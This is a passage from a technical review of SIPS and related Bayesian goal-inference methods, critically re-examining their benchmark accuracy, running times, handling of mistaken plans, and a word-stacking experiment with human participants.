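Most of these differences are small, and each test appears to have used only 30 trajectories, since nearly all the scores are multiples of one-thirtieth. If so, one trajectory changes a score by about 3 points, and the standard error of a score near 75% is about 8 points. The table supports the claim that moderate errors in these settings don't ruin the filter, but it isn't precise enough to rank those errors.

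A low score can come from the filter's wrong assumptions about an agent or from the agent's own behaviour, since agents who search less act more randomly and would be harder for any observer to read. The tests with the wrong heuristic help separate these causes. In the block task, some agents used a crude heuristic that only counts unmet conditions. The filter ranked their goal first 37% of the time when it assumed that heuristic and 43% when it assumed the better one, so their low scores came mostly from their behaviour. For agents who used the better heuristic, the score fell from 77% to 33% when the filter assumed the crude one, and that drop came from the filter's mistake.

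More surprisingly, the filter did well in the maze when it assumed a very short-sighted agent. With an assumed q of 0.8, it scored between 73% and 77% for agents whose actual q was 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, compared with 53% to 73% for the same agents when it assumed 0.95. This may be because shorter plans commit a particle to fewer actions at a time, but the samples are too small to be sure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that accuracy can even improve when the agent is better than the filter assumes. In their example, the filter counts rows and columns while the agents measure distance through the maze. The main text reports 90% accuracy for this combination, but the supplement reports 80%, and gives 90% for the case where the filter also measures distance through the maze. If the supplement is right, the example shows no improvement, because accuracy is 83% when the filter and the agents both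 count rows and columns.

The plans of human volunteers provide the best test, because nobody knows the true settings of a person's planner. SIPS scored 79% on these plans in the maze and 73% in the block task. Each volunteer solved 15 problems of each kind, choosing one action at a time. Volunteers could give up if the goal became unachievable, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe recording the actions once a person had reached the goal. The recorded plans may therefore contain few irreversible failures or none, so the scores are weak evidence of how well SIPS recognises the goals of people who get stuck.

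### When the assumed error misleads

Correcting for an agent's mistakes helps only if the observer expects roughly the right ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much this matters by simulating agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control, and inferring their rewards. When the observer modeled a biased agent as merely Boltzmann-noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had made no inference at all.

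They scored each posterior by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. In the gem maze, an observer who ignores the evidence gives each gem a probability of 1/3, for a log loss of 1.1. In the corridor example above, plan recognition gives blue a probability of less than one in a million when the agent turns, for a log loss of about 14. An observer scores this badly only by confidently ruling out the true goal, which a wrong model of the agent's errors can lead it to do.

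One of Chan and colleagues' examples resembles the failed walk. A short-sighted agent on a grid goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann observer assumes the agent knew about both and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

Their other results are more encouraging for SIPS. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

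Mistakes can be informative when the observer models them correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, and their behaviour reduced the log loss by only 0.004 from 1.386. The behaviour of drivers who planned 3 steps ahead reduced it by 0.696. The maze agent that wastes its key also reveals its goal, because it heads straight for the gem when a careful agent would have fetched more keys first.

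A small calculation shows how wrong a model can be before it misleads. Suppose people who want the blue gem often overlook a key, so that at each of several similar junctions they turn left towards it only 40% of the time. People who want the yellow gem turn left 20% of the time, and the observer knows this. For each junction, the average change in the log odds of blue over yellow is

0.4 × ln(b / 0.2) + 0.6 × ln((1 − b) / 0.8)

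where b is the observer's estimate of how often someone after blue turns left. With the correct value, 0.4, the odds of blue typically grow by 11% per junction. With b at 0.5, they still grow by 9%. With b at 0.9, which credits people with much more foresight than they have, the odds fall by almost half at every junction. More evidence then makes the observer more certain of the wrong gem. The model of blue can be wrong, provided that it is still closer to what people after blue really do than the model of yellow is.

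*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results about how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward when the reward has continuous parameters. The first is that when actions are also continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. The second result assumes strong log-concavity, under which an action that has become less likely as a reward parameter grows can't become more likely again as the parameter grows further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound.

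Neither theorem applies directly to a choice among three gems, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates their assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from a standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. Skalse and Abate consider some departure inevitable, because no simple model can capture how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

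An observer could instead learn people's errors along with their goals. Filan (2020) interviewed the researcher Rohin Shah about an attempt to do this. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team tried to learn biases from behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

The models above leave out some common errors. As one reviewer pointed out, the simulated agent in SIPS knows the rules of the maze perfectly and fails only because it doesn't think far enough ahead. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. They made 1,002 attempts that failed to achieve an intended goal or subgoal, and recovered from 916 of them. One participant planned to place an orange object before moving a yellow one, then found that moving the yellow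 one also moved the orange, a mistake that more planning wouldn't have prevented. On 57 occasions, the players hadn't worked out the level's goal, so an observer trying to infer the goal they had in mind would have found none.

Language models playing the same games failed in 822 attempts, but the researchers confirmed only seven cases in which a model's actions departed from its plan. Such slips may be the least useful of the three kinds of error to model for these agents.

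*Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) describes SIPS as robust to "human mistakes due to boundedly-rational planning". The evidence fits this description, which does not cover mistakes with other causes.

### When a mistake and another goal predict the same actions

Until the agent in the first walk turned round, someone who wanted the blue gem and had overlooked a key would have taken the same steps as someone who wanted the yellow gem. Hypotheses that predict the same actions with the same probability have equal likelihoods, so the observer can only weigh how common each goal is and how often people make that mistake until the predicted actions differ.

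After an irreversible failure, an observer may never be able to tell from later actions whether the agent failed at one goal or achieved another. Suppose an agent uses its only key on a door in front of the red gem and then stands still. It may have wanted the gem and planned badly, or it may have wanted the door open. Say the prior is 0.3 for each gem and 0.1 for opening the door, and that an agent seeking the red gem makes this mistake 5% of the time. The red gem then scores 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 against 0.1 for the door, so the observer should give the door a probability of about 87%. In the maze experiments, the observers had only the three gems as possible goals, which accounts for part of their confidence about failed plans.

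Detours raise the same problem. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes a study of a box-pushing game in which some players take long routes, some get stuck, and some depart from an efficient plan, possibly because their goal has changed.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano sees separating the good part of human decisions from the bad part as the central difficulty, and urges researchers who infer goals to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes. Observing the same failure more times doesn't help with this, but observing the agent in a different situation might. For example, the agent with the open door could be given a second key, which it will use on the next door if it wanted the gem.

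## Accuracy and running time on four planning domains

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on the hand-made walks and on a larger set of trajectories from four planning domains. Later versions of the filter are much faster, so the running times from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest.

Taxi is a standard test problem from reinforcement learning, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. It has three possible goals and 125 states. Doors, Keys and Gems is the gem maze, with three goals and about 100,000 states. Block Words is the block-stacking task, with about as many states and five possible words as goals. Intrusion Detection comes from Ramírez and Geffner's experiments. A hacker attacks up to ten servers, for example to steal data or vandalise them. It has 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, roughly the number of combinations of 100 true-or-false facts.

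For each domain, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated optimal trajectories with ordinary A* and suboptimal ones with the agent model that SIPS assumes. They ran SIPS with ten particles per goal, so the total ranged from 30 in the two smallest problems to 200 in Intrusion Detection. They kept its usual resampling threshold of one quarter and did not use rejuvenation.

They compared the method with three others. Two are versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The "unbiased" version fills in its table of values by sampling states from the whole domain. The "oracle" version, the one they used for the hand-made walks, samples only states that appear in the test trajectories. The third is the simpler variant of plan recognition as planning.

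For the suboptimal trajectories, the table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point and its average running time per step, including any preparation.

| Domain | SIPS | Unbiased IRL | Oracle IRL | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 79%, 0.15 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Gem maze | 70%, 0.87 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
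| Block Words | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

At this point, plan recognition ranked the true goal first on every optimal trajectory. SIPS did so in 67% of problems in Taxi, 80% in both the gem maze and Block Words, and 100% in Intrusion Detection.

### The inverse reinforcement learning baselines

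The paper's main result is that SIPS beats unbiased IRL in both accuracy and speed in three of the four domains. In those three, the baseline's table had mostly not converged. For Intrusion Detection, the baseline took five hours to make 250,000 updates, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ states. It then gave all 20 goals the same probability, so its score of 5% is no better than guessing. Its score of 33% in the gem maze is also at chance level.

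On Taxi, which is small enough for the table to converge, unbiased IRL was more accurate than SIPS and took less than a tenth of the time. With a good table, the observer can compute the posterior exactly, while SIPS approximates it with thirty particles that may lose the right goal. The benchmark therefore favors SIPS only on problems too large for a table.

The oracle's results show how well IRL might do in the larger domains if it knew which states would matter. At the three-quarter point, the oracle ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every domain except Block Words, where it was slightly behind on the suboptimal trajectories. Its running times are understated, though, because they exclude the time needed to find the relevant states.

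The oracle was much less confident than SIPS. Halfway through the suboptimal Block Words trajectories, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.29, compared with 0.89 for SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute SIPS's confidence to its assumption of planning noise instead of action noise. The oracle's settings also contribute to the gap. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and α was 1 in this benchmark, so the best action is at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. A larger α would have made the oracle more confident, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose 1 because it did well in early trials. They used 5 when they compared the methods with human judgements.

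The running times of SIPS and IRL are hard to compare directly. SIPS ran in Julia on a 1.9 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory, while the IRL programs ran in Python on a 2.9 GHz i9 with 32 GB. The i9 is the faster processor, but Python is usually slower than Julia for this kind of work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also counted the states each method visited, a measure that doesn't depend on the machine. In the gem maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states per trajectory, while unbiased IRL made 250,000 visits, about 120 times as many. In Intrusion Detection, IRL made about 19 times as many. A visit doesn't involve the same work in both methods, but the counts confirm that SIPS needed far less search.

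### Plan recognition was slower and usually more accurate

The paper's main results table omits plan recognition, but the supplement compares it with SIPS. That comparison is fairer, because both methods ran on the same machine and used the same A* software. It is also less favourable to SIPS, which was faster in every domain but did not rank the true goal first more often than plan recognition in any of them at the three-quarter point.

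Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that plan recognition needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. In Intrusion Detection, the average times in the table differ by a factor of only about 12 (330 seconds against 27). The figure of 30 fits the time for each additional step on the optimal trajectories, which was 381 seconds for plan recognition and 12 for SIPS. On the suboptimal trajectories, those times were 332 and 3.9 seconds, a factor of 85.

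These ratios differ so much because SIPS does most of its computation at the first observation. In the suboptimal Intrusion Detection runs, that observation took SIPS 400 seconds to process because all 200 particles had empty plans. Plan recognition took 281 seconds. The averages imply trajectories of about 17 steps, so the first observation accounted for about 86% of SIPS's total time. If a trajectory had 100 steps and each step after the first took as long as in these runs, SIPS would average about 8 seconds per step instead of 27.

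The long start matters less when the observer knows the starting state in advance, because it can make the first plans before the agent moves and then needs about 4 seconds for each action. If the observer arrives just as the agent begins, it would wait almost seven minutes for a first answer.

SIPS's advantage is smaller when measured by states visited than by running time. Plan recognition visited about four times as many states as SIPS in the suboptimal Intrusion Detection runs, and about twice as many in Block Words, but its average time per step was around nine to twelve times as long in both domains. SIPS's speed advantage may therefore come partly from how the programs carried out the search, as well as from visiting fewer states.

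In Taxi, plan recognition scored 100% at the three-quarter point, but it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.53 on suboptimal trajectories and 0.44 on optimal ones. If β was 1, as in the published maze examples, the true goal would get a probability of at least 0.58 whenever it led both other goals by even one step. Many of these successes were therefore probably ties for first place. SIPS gave the true goal an average of 0.62 and 0.64, respectively, and unbiased IRL gave it 0.79 on both sets, although both methods ranked it first less often than plan recognition did.

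In the gem maze, after a quarter of each suboptimal walk, SIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.35, barely above the initial one-third. Yet according to the supplement, the true gem ranked first in 75% of cases. Either it usually had a very small lead, or ties counted as correct here as well. Average probability is a better guide this early in a walk, and none of the methods had raised it much for the true gem.

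At the three-quarter point, plan recognition still gave the true goal a higher average probability than SIPS in the gem maze, 0.64 to 0.54 on the suboptimal walks and 0.81 to 0.70 on the optimal ones. In Block Words, SIPS gave the true word a higher average probability than plan recognition on the suboptimal trajectories, 0.96 to 0.91, but a lower one on the optimal trajectories, 0.78 to 0.91.

The samples are small. In Block Words, the percentages and standard deviations are consistent with 15 optimal and 30 suboptimal trajectories, so SIPS's scores of 80% and 97% would mean three errors on the optimal trajectories and one on the suboptimal ones. That is too few to conclude that SIPS finds it harder to infer the goals of optimal agents. In the gem maze, the scores are consistent with 20 suboptimal trajectories for SIPS and 30 for plan recognition, so the two methods may not have had the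 same test set.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that accuracy at a few checkpoints misses much of how a method's inferences develop, and that most of these domains don't allow irreversible failures. The benchmark therefore captures little of SIPS's ability to recognise the goals behind failed plans, which plan recognition lacks.

### One run in five on the wrong goal

In Intrusion Detection, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41, at both the halfway and three-quarter points of the suboptimal trajectories. The standard deviation is large enough to show that SIPS gave the true goal a low probability in some runs.

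The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 with average m can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), and it equals this limit only if every number is 0 or 1. For an average of 0.80, the limit is 0.40, or 0.41 with the usual small-sample correction for 40 runs. A standard deviation near this limit means that SIPS was almost certain of the true goal in about four runs out of five and gave it almost no probability in the fifth. SIPS also ranked the true goal first in 80% of runs, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

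There were probably 40 runs, two for each goal, since that fits the other figures for this domain. Eight of them would then have failed at each checkpoint. The averages don't show whether the same eight failed both times, but they probably did, because a lost goal can't return without rejuvenation.

The hackers' actions contained enough evidence to identify their goals. Plan recognition ranked the true goal first in every run after a quarter of the trajectory, and by the halfway point it gave that goal an average probability of 0.99. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 58% of runs after a quarter of the trajectory and in 80% at the halfway point, but did not improve after that.

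With 200 particles, the threshold is 50, so the filter resamples whenever only the ten particles for one goal match the observations. If the ten particles for the true goal each have two facts wrong at that point, their weights are lower by a factor of 19², or 361, under the usual noise settings, and together they have about 0.3% of the total weight. In that case, 200 independent draws leave no particles for the true goal 58% of the time. With three facts wrong, this happens 97% of the time.

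A particle can have two facts wrong even if its goal is right. Suppose a hacker needs to break into two servers and can start with either. If the real hacker starts with one and the simulated hacker with the other, the particle is wrong about both servers. After the next step, both hackers have broken into both servers, but the particle keeps its lower weight, and the filter may already have resampled. This may have happened in the failed runs, though we can't confirm this from the published averages.

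SIPS had no such failures on the optimal trajectories, where it gave the true goal a probability of 1.00 from the halfway point on. If there were 20 of these trajectories and SIPS had a one-in-five chance of failing on each, it would succeed on all 20 only about 1% of the time. Suboptimal plans therefore probably make SIPS more likely to lose the true goal.

These failures would matter a lot to a helper that acts on the filter's answer. Chan and colleagues used log loss, where lower is better. An observer who ignored the evidence and gave each of the 20 goals a probability of 1/20 would score 3.0. If eight runs in 40 gave the true goal a probability below about one in 3 million, SIPS's average would be worse than 3.0, even with the other 32 runs nearly perfect. If the true goal had no particles left, the log loss would be infinite.

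### Faster planners and compiled software

Doing more of the work before observing the agent can save time. Mann (2021), in *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains*, trained neural networks to infer goals directly from states. When the training problems resembled the test problems, the networks were about as accurate as SIPS late in a trajectory and took far less time, even with training time averaged over their uses. SIPS was more accurate early in the trajectories and on problems less like the training set. Mann suggested combining the two by having a network propose hypotheses for SIPS to check.

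SIPS also became faster. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan reports that it can process 10 to 75 actions per second on a single CPU, and gives the example of a gem maze at 13.3 milliseconds per step. In 2020, the average in the gem maze was 0.86 seconds per step over both sets of trajectories, about 65 times as long. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis describes the speed as faster than real time and attributes it to combining fast symbolic planners with sequential Monte Carlo.

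Part of the improvement probably comes from switching to the policy version of the filter, whose deterministic planner needs only one hypothesis per goal. In the gem maze, this reduces the number of hypotheses from thirty to three.

The software also changed. In 2020, PDDL.jl was an interpreter, which worked through a domain's rules every time the planner computed an action's effects. In *PDDL.jl*, Zhi-Xuan (2022) added a compiler, which turns the rules into specialised code before planning begins. The published speeds don't separate the effect of the compiler from those of the new planner and newer computers.

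In block stacking, SIPS took 4.15 seconds per step in 2020 to consider five words, or about 0.8 seconds per word. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the newer planner to consider every possible word, of which there were 145 to 807 depending on the problem. This took an average of 7.31 seconds per action, or about 9 to 50 milliseconds per word. They used a newer laptop, and the planner updated its estimates only at every second step.

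There are no new accuracy figures for the four domains to go with the newer speeds. The 2020 accuracy figures are not a substitute, because the policy version can make different errors from the original.

*Research Statement* also describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than IRL baselines, citing the 2020 paper, and Zhi-Xuan (2025) repeats the figure in *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*. In the 2020 results, only the gem maze fits this range. Unbiased IRL took about 180 times as long as SIPS per step in that domain and about 1,000 times as long to start. It took about 38 times as long per step on average in Intrusion Detection and 15 times as long in Block Words, but it was faster than SIPS in Taxi.

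## Guessing a word among hundreds as blocks are stacked

In the 2020 benchmark, the observer had a list of at most 20 possible goals. Nobody supplies such a list outside a benchmark, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not use one in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. In their task, a person stacks lettered blocks, and the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Nine to eleven blocks can spell as many as 807 such words.

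The open-ended SIPS filter starts with no candidate goals. After each action, it generates a few possible words, then uses inverse planning to check whether someone trying to spell each one would have acted this way.

### Completing a partial word

The candidates come from subgoals the person has already achieved. Someone who has boiled a kettle may want tea, and someone who has put an N on a G may be spelling "song". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people know from experience which subgoals tend to occur together, so one quickly brings the rest to mind.

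In the word game, an n-gram model represents this experience. It gives the probability of a letter from the few letters next to it, learned from a list of words weighted by how common they are. Words read from top to bottom and towers grow upwards, so the blocks already in place form the end of the word and the model supplies the letters that go in front. An extra 5% chance of stopping after each letter makes long words harder to guess.

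The proposal first chooses which tower to complete. It starts with the one the person has just added to, and completes it with probability p / (p + r), where p is the tower's probability under the n-gram model and r is the probability of an equally tall tower of random blocks. If it rejects that tower, or the person has just removed a block, it checks for a tower that the block underneath could extend, in case the person was trying to reach that block. If nothing there looks like part of a word either, it picks any tower in the scene, favouring the more word-like ones.

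### The loop

After each action, the filter does the following:

1. It draws N new words from the proposal.
2. For each new word, it runs the planner over the whole history and computes how probable the person's actions were under that goal.
3. It gives the new word a weight equal to its prior times this probability, divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. For each word it already held, it updates the policy and multiplies the weight by the probability of the latest action.
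5. It resamples the old and new words together, down to N.
6. It merges identical words and adds up their weights.

This is a form of rejuvenation, but it differs from the goal move in the 2020 algorithm. It adds new words after every action as alternatives to the old ones, with no accept-or-reject step, so a lost goal can return at the next step.

Merging loses no information because the planner is deterministic. It leaves the filter with at most N distinct words, and often fewer. The comparison in step 5 is fair only if the old and new weights are on the same scale, so the filter can't rescale the old weights to sum to one between actions.

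### Why "pink" drops out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the loop with a person who puts an I on top of N and K. The tower now reads "ink", and the proposal suggests "pink". The person then puts a T on top of the P. P is still likely to precede "ink" under the n-gram model, but someone who wanted to spell "pink" would be unlikely to cover the block they needed next.

Suppose N is 2 and the T was originally on an S, so a person who wants to spell "sink" has to move it. The probabilities in this example are made up. After the first action, the filter draws "pink", which has probability 0.4 under the proposal, and "sink", which has probability 0.1. After the second action, the new tower doesn't look like part of a word, so the proposal is now based on the S that the person has just uncovered. The filter draws both words again, but "sink" now has probability 0.5 and "pink" has probability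 0.1.

| Candidate | Prior | First action | Second action | Proposal | Weight × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pink", held since the first action | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 9 |
| "sink", held since the first action | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 225 |
| "sink", new | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 45 |
| "pink", new | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 36 |

"Pink" has one seventh of the total weight. If the filter resamples with two independent draws, it loses "pink" with probability (6/7)², or 73%, and merges the two copies of "sink" into one.

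The older copy of "sink" has five times the weight of the newer one, though they are the same word with the same history. The proposal was less likely to suggest "sink" the first time, so the older copy received more weight. After the first action, "sink" had twice the weight of "pink", although "pink" was twice as probable. This evens out over many runs, because the proposal draws "pink" four times as often, but not in a single run with two particles.

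### Dividing by a probability that is hard to compute

The table takes the proposal's probability for each word as known. In the actual filter, the n-gram model gives the probability of a word once the proposal has chosen a tower, but the word's overall probability is a sum over all the ways of choosing a tower.

*Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022) proves that a filter can replace the exact proposal probability with a random number w. The weight is still correct on average as long as 1/w averages to the reciprocal of the exact probability. Suppose a proposal tosses a fair coin to choose between two n-gram models, which give "pink" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The overall probability of "pink" is then 0.3, and its reciprocal is 3.33. Now let w be the probability under whichever model produced the word. When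 "pink" comes up, the first model produced it five times out of six, so 1/w is 2 in those cases and 10 in the rest, which also averages 3.33.

The drawback is extra noise, since one copy of "pink" gets five times the weight of another for no good reason. Lew and colleagues mention that such estimates can have infinite variance when the guess about the hidden choice comes from a broad prior. *Probabilistic Programming with Stochastic Probabilities* (Lew, Ghavamizadeh and colleagues, 2023) tested estimates of this kind on six inference problems and found that their noise mostly did not affect convergence.

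Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the same trick to towers, setting w to the probability of the word given the chosen tower, and state that its reciprocal has the right average. This is true only if every tower that the proposal might choose could be completed into the word. Written out, with τ for the tower and Q for the proposal's probabilities, the average is

E[1/w | g] = Σ Q(τ) / Q(g)

where the sum covers only the towers that can become g. In the coin example both models could produce "pink", so the sum was 1. Towers are different. Say the proposal chooses "ink" with probability 0.8 and then completes it to "pink" with probability 0.5, which gives the 0.4 in the table. No other tower in the scene can become "pink", so w is always 0.5 and 1/w is always 2, when it should be 2.5. The weight is 20% too low. For a word whose only suitable tower comes up 5% of the time, it is 20 times too low.

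The conditions that Lew and colleagues set for particle filters rule this case out, because the procedure that guesses the hidden choice must never guess one that couldn't have led to the result. Their own clustering algorithm meets this condition by considering only merges compatible with the final clustering when it reconstructs the order in which it merged data points. For the word game, the simplest fix would probably be to add up the probability of the word over all the towers, since eleven blocks can form at most eleven towers and the proposal involves few other choices.

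If the program follows the published description, the filter favours words that extend the person's current tower, beyond what the planning model and the prior justify. Adding particles doesn't reduce this distortion.

### One hundred people and sixteen scenes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter with human guesses. They recruited 100 people in the United States, each of whom watched 8 of the 16 scenes. Each time the animation paused, participants could add words to a list of guesses or remove them. A correct word on a list of n guesses earned 10/n cents, which discouraged long lists.

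The scenes came in four kinds. In the "bottom-up friendly" scenes, the person stacks the word more or less in order. The "irrational alternatives" scenes contain a moment like the burial of the P. In the "garden paths" scenes, the first few actions suggest the wrong word. The last kind uses long or uncommon words as goals ("aft", "chump", "wizard" and "banish").

The filter, run with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 particles, was compared with two other models. Enumeration plans from the start for every word the blocks can spell. The second model used the proposal alone, without inverse planning.

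The main measure is intersection over union, which compares the probabilities that the model and the participants give each word. The smaller of the two probabilities for each word is summed over all words, then divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one side is certain of "pink" and the other is split evenly between "pink" and "sink", the result is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

| Compared with the participants | Overall | Bottom-up friendly | Irrational alternatives | Garden paths | Uncommon words |
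|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Filter, 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Filter, 50 particles | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Enumeration | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Proposal alone, 50 draws | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The filter matches the participants most closely in every kind of scene, though only by a modest margin. The choice of prior makes a bigger difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to flatten the word frequencies considerably, because people playing a word game readily guess words that are rare in ordinary text. With the raw frequencies, enumeration's overlap with the participants falls from 0.31 to 0.19.

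The filter's score also depends on the proposal. With a cruder proposal that picks any word-like tower and ignores the latest action, the two-particle filter scores 0.29, lower than enumeration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first fitted the planner and the prior using enumeration, then chose the proposal, its stopping probability and the number of particles to match the human answers. The filter therefore had some extra settings to tune.

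They also left out 175 of the 800 responses, 36 because the participant never changed the list and 139 because they only added words and never removed any. They assumed these people had ignored the instructions, which is likely in many cases. But some may have still believed their early guesses, and leaving them out would make people look better at dropping bad hypotheses than they are.

Using two particles also best matched how much guesses varied between participants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as evidence that people consider only a few sampled hypotheses. But participants' guesses could also vary because some people know different words or play word games more often, and runs of the filter don't differ in these ways.

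### "Atom", "custom" and "chump"

In one garden-path scene, the goal is "mother" but the early moves suggest "tom", "atom" or "custom". At step 8, participants still favoured "atom", and the two-particle filter still ranked "tom" first. The proposal on its own had shifted to "her" and "other", because it uses only the current towers and keeps no earlier guesses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these scenes to produce mistakes that exact Bayesian reasoning should avoid, but enumeration made them too. At step 8, the three words it ranked highest were "tom", "atom" and "custom". Its accuracy averaged 0.11 over the garden-path scenes, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for the proposal alone. This is probably because the fitted model gives careless actions a fairly high probability. With β at 1, an action that adds two steps to the shortest route is only about seven times less likely than the best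 action, so it takes several such actions to overturn a strong early guess.

Participants were generally slower to give up their early guesses than the filter with many particles. The filter proposes new words after every action, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people look for new hypotheses only when the old ones stop working.

The "chump" scene shows the opposite failure, in which hardly anyone thinks of the right answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the moves to bring "jump" and "hump" to mind. At the third of five pauses, a few participants listed "chump", which put it fifth among the guesses, but by step 10 it had dropped out of the top five. It came first only at step 12, the last pause. The two-particle filter also missed it until then. Enumeration, which considers every word throughout, ranked it third at step 10.

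"Chump" is less common than its rivals, so enumeration also starts it with a low probability. Enough evidence can overcome a low prior, but it can't raise the probability of a word that the proposal never suggests.

The "stake" scene shows what inverse planning contributes. At step 10 the person puts an M on top of an F, which makes little sense for anyone spelling "make" or "fake". The participants, the filter and enumeration all ranked "take" first, while the proposal on its own ranked "make" first. Across the scenes with irrational alternatives, the participants gave the true word a higher probability than the proposal on its own did (0.18 versus 0.13 to 0.16), so they were doing more than completing words.

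### Seven seconds or a quarter of a second

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured speed on a laptop with two versions of the planner, both with a budget of 100. The faster version uses breadth-first search at every second step, and the slower one uses A* at every step. Accuracy is the average probability given to the true word, and the spread is its standard deviation across runs with the faster planner.

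| Method | Faster planner: seconds per action | Accuracy | Spread | Slower planner: seconds per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Filter, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.32 | 0.186 |
| Filter, 5 particles | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.67 | 0.197 |
| Filter, 10 particles | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 1.18 | 0.191 |
| Filter, 20 particles | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 | 2.14 | 0.204 |
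| Filter, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 4.73 | 0.203 |

The accuracies look low because they include the early part of each scene, when hundreds of words are still possible. The participants averaged 0.139. The proposal alone, which needs no planner, scored between 0.139 and 0.147 and took at most 3 milliseconds.

With ten particles, the filter is 28 times as fast as enumeration and no less accurate. Going from 2 particles to 50 multiplies its running time by only 12, probably because the filter merges the many duplicate particles and can reuse likelihoods it has already computed.

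More particles make the result more consistent but hardly change the average. The spread is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of particles, as it is for an average of independent draws. For the proposal alone, the average stays the same because each draw has the same chance of being the true word. If that chance is 14%, then on average 14% of the draws are right, whether there are 2 or 50 of them.

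A better planner raises the average more than extra particles do. Switching to A* raises enumeration from 0.153 to 0.186, while going from 2 to 50 particles with the faster planner adds 0.001. Once the filter holds a handful of words, its accuracy depends more on how well it predicts what someone who wanted those words would do than on how many words it holds.

### How two particles can match hundreds of words

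In the table comparing compute, two particles score higher than enumeration, 0.177 against 0.153, even though enumeration computes the exact posterior for the given model and two particles are far too few to represent a posterior over hundreds of words.

Some of this lead may not be real. In the main results, which use the same settings as far as the paper describes them, the two-particle filter and enumeration both score 0.153. The two sets of figures agree to within 0.01 for the other particle counts but differ by 0.024 for two particles. With 100 two-particle runs per scene, that is about three times the difference chance would normally produce, and the paper doesn't explain it. With the slower planner, the two methods tie at 0.186, so two particles beat enumeration in one comparison out of three.

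The larger filters lead more consistently, which needs explaining because a filter that approximates the posterior should get closer to enumeration as it gets more particles. With fifty particles, it still scores 0.176 or 0.178.

Small-sample bias can't be the cause. With very few draws, a filter's answer is biased towards its proposal. Suppose the exact posterior gives the true word 5%, the proposal draws it 15% of the time, and both spread the rest evenly over the other words. A filter with one draw gives the true word 15% on average. This falls to about 8% with two draws and 5.1% with fifty. The published accuracies show no such decline. The proposal alone is also less accurate than enumeration in these scenes, so bias towards it should, if anything, have lowered the score.

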